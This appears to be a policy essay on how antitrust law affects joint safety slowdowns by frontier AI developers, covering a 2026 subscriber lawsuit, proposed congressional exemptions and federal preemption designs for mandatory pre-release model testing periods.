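Some of this caution may be excessive. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But a company's lawyers have little to gain from approving a risky conversation. If they are wrong, the company could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

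### The subscribers' suit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

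The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies could slow down on its own, and that all of them could ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (complaint, quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the largest companies control its safety.

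The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required a complaint to contain facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough by itself. Praising an essay falls short of promising to delay a product. But a public invitation that three rivals accept within a day is stronger evidence than many antitrust plaintiffs have. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described intense pressure against slowing down alone. A judge could read this as a motive for a secret deal, or as the reason the staff were openly asking the government for help. No ruling appears in news reports up to early December.

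Amodei's essay anticipated the legal problem. It said the government needn't take part in safety talks between developers, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Both may be right, since developers can already publish their own safeguards and help write open tests, but a binding promise to delay together would be reckless without legal protection.

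A waiver from the executive branch might not be enough either, because subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

### An exemption, guidance or a higher floor

Only Congress can give developers reliable protection from private antitrust suits. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The exemption would let companies share information about certain serious AI risks, such as help with making weapons or the loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's training or release if they first sent the attorney general a written notice explaining the risk and the restriction.

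A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement made in bad faith. Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on July 23 with two members of the House. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters.

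*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. The exemption was still a proposal in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers needed one (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

Most of the experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", much as the steel producers did. Another feared that new technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department issue business review letters, which tell companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The Chamber polled its own panel informally,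 so the results are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

Guidance would help. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were working on new ones in July 2026. But Just Security's article, whose authors helped to develop the exemption bill, says that individual letters often take months and that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or displace state law. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

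That precedent better supports an exemption for sharing information than one for joint delays. A warning about a hacker usually leaves every company free to compete, while a joint delay directly limits what customers can buy.

#### Would an exemption protect the incumbents?

Critics suspect that the leading developers care more about protecting themselves from competition than about preventing catastrophe. The Trump administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the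 request a ruse.

The objection is weaker for a pause than it appears, because if four leading developers stop for six months, a start-up that hasn't signed can use the time to catch up. But the leaders could agree to pause only the kind of research in which a smaller rival among them was ahead. They would all save money too, since a company that doesn't fear being overtaken can spend less on staff and computing power.

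Shared standards are a greater danger to newcomers. A test that costs $20 million is a minor expense for the largest developers but could ruin a small one, especially if customers or insurers insist on it. Joint efforts to prevent distillation raise a similar concern, because companies that decide together which customers look suspicious could cut off a legitimate competitor. The July amendment states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts or price-fixing, but it doesn't include a similar statement about joint delays.

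The amendment also requires companies only to notify the attorney general, not to wait for approval, and it keeps their notices secret. A better exemption would require approval by a short deadline and publication of at least a summary of each agreement. It would also need a one-way rule, because the amendment covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation" as well as release, and developers could argue that agreeing to test less reduces risk. According to Just Security, the bill introduced on July 23 would let a court stop even a good-faith agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the risks it was meant to reduce. That check is useful, but the Justice Department would have to notice the problem and go to court.

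#### Making the agreement unnecessary

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obey the same statute aren't conspiring. In the testing example, a law requiring eight weeks from everyone would give the three careful developers what they wanted from their agreement. Unlike an exemption, it would also bind a fourth developer that had refused to join.

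Incumbents can also lobby for a legal minimum that suits them, but a legislature has to debate it in public and can set lighter duties for small companies.

A state could raise the floor this way unless Congress has displaced its power to do so. It would have more trouble permitting developers to agree on anything stricter than its statute. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't reach restraints that a state imposes itself, but when private companies set the terms, they are exempt only if the state clearly intends to displace competition and actively supervises what they agree. A sentence in a state AI law saying that industry codes may exceed the minimum would therefore give developers very little protection.

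The drawback of relying on a higher legal minimum is that it takes time to pass. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass a mandatory stopping rule, and a dangerous capability could appear before it did. A narrow exemption for joint delays makes most sense as a temporary measure until such a rule passes. Congress could limit each protected delay to a few months and end the exemption once a legal duty covered the same risk, so that companies couldn't keep using a private agreement in place of the law.

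## One frontier model under each legal design

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model. Federal law requires 30 days of outside testing before release, and one state requires 90 for any model offered to people there. The industry's code recommends 45 days, and the developer's own safety framework promises 60. The developer's contract with a bank in another state requires delivery on day 20 and charges the developer $100,000 for each day it is late. The bank has ordered the developer's next model on the same terms, and before that model is ready, the developer wants to cut the testing period promised in its framework from 60 days to 40.

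No American state has a testing rule quite like these. CSIS found that earlier versions of bills in California and New York would have required outside evaluation, but the final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used it. Illinois requires a yearly audit rather than a fixed period of testing for each model.

The table assumes that federal law requires a developer to follow its published framework, as California's SB 53 does, but lets the developer rewrite that framework unless the legal design forbids it. "60, then 40" means 60 days for the first model and 40 for the next.

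| Design | Days required in other states | Days required in the strict state | Who can enforce them | The bank's 20-day clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-derogation alone | 60, then 40 | Probably 90 | Federal government; strict state for its own rule | Becomes a 30-day clause |
| Floor preemption | 60, then 40 | 90 | Federal government; strict state for its own rule | Can't justify an early release, but the late fee may survive |
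| Anti-backsliding for published commitments | 60 for both models | Probably 90 | Federal government; strict state for its own rule | Can't justify an early release, and the late fee probably fails |
| National ceiling | 60, then 40 | 60, then 40 | Federal government; states only if Congress lets them enforce federal law | Can't justify an early release, but the late fee may survive |
| Safe harbour at 45 days | 60, then 40, but 45 to keep the protection | Probably 90 | Both governments; injured people only if testing lasted under 45 days | Can't justify an early release, but the late fee may survive |

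The industry's 45 days matter only in the last row, because a voluntary code binds nobody by itself. The strict state's rule is only "probably" safe where the federal law doesn't mention state law. The developer would argue that Congress chose 30 days as the right balance. The state would answer that a developer can obey both laws by testing for 90 days, much as employers could obey both laws in the California pregnancy leave case. The state would probably win, but a sentence in the federal law preserving stricter state rules would avoid the lawsuit.

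### What the bank can still demand

A non-derogation rule copied from labour law would void the bank's clause only to the extent that it goes below 30 days, so the bank could demand delivery on day 30. But the developer has still promised 60 days of testing in its framework. If it keeps that promise, it delivers 30 days late and the bank can claim $3 million.

The developer could argue that the law barred an earlier release because the law requires the developer to follow its own framework. The bank would reply that the developer wrote the framework and could have changed it. Cutting the promise to 40 days would reduce the bill to $1 million. The rule therefore protects the legal minimum but lets a customer charge the developer for doing more.

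Floor preemption does not change the contract. A court probably would not order a release that breaks the law, but it might still enforce the late fee. If the fee ran from day 20, keeping the 60-day promise would cost $4 million.

The anti-backsliding rule partly helps the developer by giving it a much better reason to refuse a large customer like the bank. The developer can't weaken its framework, and a court would probably not make it pay for obeying a rule it had no power to change. But a rival whose framework never promised more than 30 days can deliver on day 30, and the bank may buy from that rival next time. A developer that expected this might have promised only 40 days from the start, as in the two-period example.

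### What a ceiling removes

Under a national ceiling, the developer's promise of 60 days is binding even though federal law requires only 30. The ceiling stops states from requiring more than 30 days but doesn't stop a developer from promising more, and here federal law makes the promise enforceable. A hospital that had written the 60 days into its own contract could probably enforce them too, since private promises survive most kinds of preemption.

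People in the strict state still lose a lot of protection. Testing drops from 90 days to 60, and then to 40 when the developer changes its mind, although Congress never lowered its own minimum.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have had this effect. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it barred new state obligations on independent verification as well as audits, and a 90-day outside test looks like verification.

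The change could make things worse at first. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would have displaced state laws immediately, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. The deadlines in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) support this objection. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors. The largest developers wouldn't need to hire an assessor until a year after the regulator licensed one with room for them. Developers also wouldn't have to follow their own frameworks until at least a year after the Act passed.

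If the ceiling in the testing case followed that timetable, the strict state's 90 days would stop applying immediately, and for a year nobody could enforce the developer's 60 days under federal law. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

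Congress has not settled on a design. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws. Under any of the three main bills of early December, the testing case would probably fall in the floor preemption row. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would delay most of its measures for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but the strict state's 90 days would still apply in that state in the meantime.

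### Why the safe harbour stops the cut at 45

Suppose the safe harbour protects a developer from negligence claims if it tests for at least 45 days, and leaves every statute in force. At first the safe harbour changes nothing, because a developer that tests for 60 days already qualifies. The law would let the developer later cut its promise to 40 days, but it would lose the protection if it tested for fewer than 45, so it will probably cut only to 45.

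Outside the strict state, the safe harbour does better in this case than non-derogation or floor preemption, which both let the developer cut testing to 40 days. But it also makes the cut from 60 days to 45 more attractive, because the extra 15 days earn no more protection. If those days would have revealed a flaw that later hurt someone, the victim couldn't sue for negligence.

A safe harbour that also counted as compliance with federal and state law would do more damage, because it would reduce both periods, the developer's 60 days and the strict state's 90, to 45 days. The law should therefore limit the protection to negligence claims and state that it doesn't excuse a broken promise.

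### Who would sue?

Neither party to the contract wants more testing. The bank wants the model early, and the developer wants to avoid the late fee. The people the tests protect are not parties to the contract, so enforcement depends mostly on governments.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. If the bank could enforce its fee from day 20, a developer that released the first model on that day would avoid $4 million in late fees and come out $3 million ahead after paying the maximum penalty.

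The July FRONTIER Act has a better rule because it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If the violation lasted from day 20 to day 60, the maximum fine would be $40 million. The U.S. House of Representatives text also lets the federal attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which is probably more useful than a fine because it can stop an unsafe release before anyone gets hurt.

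State attorneys general could also sue under the Act if they had signed up to receive the developers' incident reports. That would help if the federal government lost interest in enforcing it. But a state couldn't sue over a violation that the federal attorney general was already pursuing, and a later federal case would put the state's case on hold. The hold would end only if a court dismissed the federal claim without deciding it. A weak federal case could therefore block a stronger state one. It would be better to let both cases continue and subtract any federal fine from the state fine.

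### What a workable clause must contain

A one-way clause for frontier AI needs eight elements:

| Element | In the testing case | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Duties covered | The 30-day minimum, any longer period the developer has published, evaluators' access, and the right to report a violation | A contract keeps the test but makes it useless |
| Effect on weaker terms | The delivery date moves to the first day on which release is lawful, and no late fee runs before then | A customer charges the developer for protecting the public |
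| Penalty for including them | A fine for each contract with a clearly unlawful term, even if nobody uses it | The term stays in standard contracts and people obey it |
| Who may sue | Federal and state attorneys general, with reports from staff and evaluators | The only people who know about the violation have no reason to complain |
| Notice | Publication of the planned cut and its reasons before it takes effect | The developer cuts the promise first and explains afterwards |
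| Grounds for relief | A short list, which a regulator applies by a deadline | Developers must keep useless tests, so they promise less |
| Emergency exception | An urgent repair can go out before its tests finish | Users stay exposed to a known flaw |
| Review date | A yearly review, with the old minimum in force until a new one replaces it | The 30 days become outdated, or lapse by accident |

#### Making the test mean something

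A period of thirty calendar days may include very little testing. If evaluators wait three weeks for access, they have nine days left. The clause should count only days when evaluators have the access the law requires.

Testing also requires enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a government testing requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

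A second gap is that a one-way clause protecting testing time doesn't by itself prevent the release of a model that fails its tests. Evaluators might report a serious danger on day 50, and the developer could finish the tests and release the model on day 61 without breaking any rule about testing time. ARI makes a similar objection to the July FRONTIER Act, which left the initial release decision to developers, although the government could step in if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Two of the December bills go further, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards.

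#### Hearing about violations

ARI also complains that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill let members of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but that term covers events such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model. An employee who knew that the developer had cut a 60-day test to 20 days would have no such incident to report. The clause should make a missed safety duty reportable even if no harm has followed.

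The evaluators are an even better source because they know how long they had. The July bill has useful wording for this, requiring licensed assessors to send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time and to describe any material limits on their access. In the testing case, the regulator would learn about a shortened test even if the developer didn't mention it.

But a careless assessor would have little to fear from lawsuits under that bill. After a death or serious injury, the victim or their representative could sue a licensed assessor only for "willful misconduct", and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill relies on the regulator to revoke the licences of bad assessors. Some protection is reasonable, since a small testing firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe and might otherwise refuse the work. But immunity for ordinary carelessness seems too much, and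 a cap on damages would solve the same problem.

#### Notice before the cut

Like SB 53, the July FRONTIER Act lets a developer justify a material change to its framework up to 30 days after making it.

Replacing "after" with "before" would help, but not enough. The developer could announce the cut on the first day of testing, let it take effect on day 30, and release the same model on day 40. The clause should therefore keep the 60-day promise in force for any model already in testing when the cut takes effect.

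The bill's definition of a material change includes improvements as well as cuts. A developer that wants to raise its promise from 60 days to 75 shouldn't have to wait a month, so advance notice should apply only to changes that might reduce protection. The bill would also have the regulator write criteria for what counts as material, which could settle easy cases in advance, such as a shorter test or fewer evaluators.

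Some reasons for weakening a promise will be confidential. The July bill lets developers redact published reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction and send the regulator the full version. The same procedure would work for notices of a weaker promise.

#### Relief by a deadline

The Clean Water Act's exceptions are a good starting point for defining the grounds on which a developer may lower a safeguard. The best available model for the procedure is the July FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders, although those orders impose restrictions on developers, whereas relief from a lock would lift one.

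Under that section, the commerce secretary must state in each order what would justify lifting it. The developer can apply to have it lifted, and the secretary must grant or refuse the application within 14 days, with written reasons. After a refusal, the secretary can quickly reject a new application that rests on no substantial new facts.

A clause for the testing case could adapt this fairly easily. When the developer promises to test for 60 days, it would also publish what evidence would justify a shorter test, for example that the last 20 days had found nothing important in several previous models. It would later apply for relief with that evidence. Fourteen days may be too short to check the evidence, but a month should usually be enough.

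In a hearing on an emergency order, the government must justify the restriction. But when a developer wants to weaken its own promise, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, since it has most of the evidence.

The law must also settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. The better compromise seems to be to keep the old period in force and let the developer ask a court to order a decision. Treating silence as approval would let an understaffed agency weaken safeguards without deciding to, and if silence counted as refusal, the agency could keep a useless rule in place by doing nothing.

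#### Emergencies and review

An emergency exception should cover urgent repairs, but not a customer's delivery date or a rival's launch. If delivery dates counted, the bank could trigger the exception by writing a deadline into its contract.

The July bill's limits on temporary government orders would also suit a developer's exception. A temporary order lasts at most 45 days, and the government can't issue another on the same facts. The government must usually warn the developer first, but if there isn't time, it must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

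Copying the 45 days wouldn't work in the testing case, because a developer that releases a repair on day 2 of a 60-day test needs the exception for another 58 days. The exception could instead end on day 60, and the developer would have to finish the tests or withdraw the new version by then. The developer would notify the regulator on the day it released the repair, and it couldn't use the exception twice for the same flaw.

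The July bill's yearly review of minimum requirements is a reasonable model for the review date. Better testing methods may make ten days enough, or more capable models may make 30 days far too few. To lower the minimum, a regulator should have to meet the same grounds for relief as a developer.

A ceiling needs an expiry date instead, like the three-year limit in the June draft. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) also proposed a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress often misses deadlines, so it matters what happens if it does nothing. The strict state could again require 90 days of testing if a three-year ceiling expired. But if the federal minimum expired, developers in most other states would have no legal duty to test for longer than they had promised.
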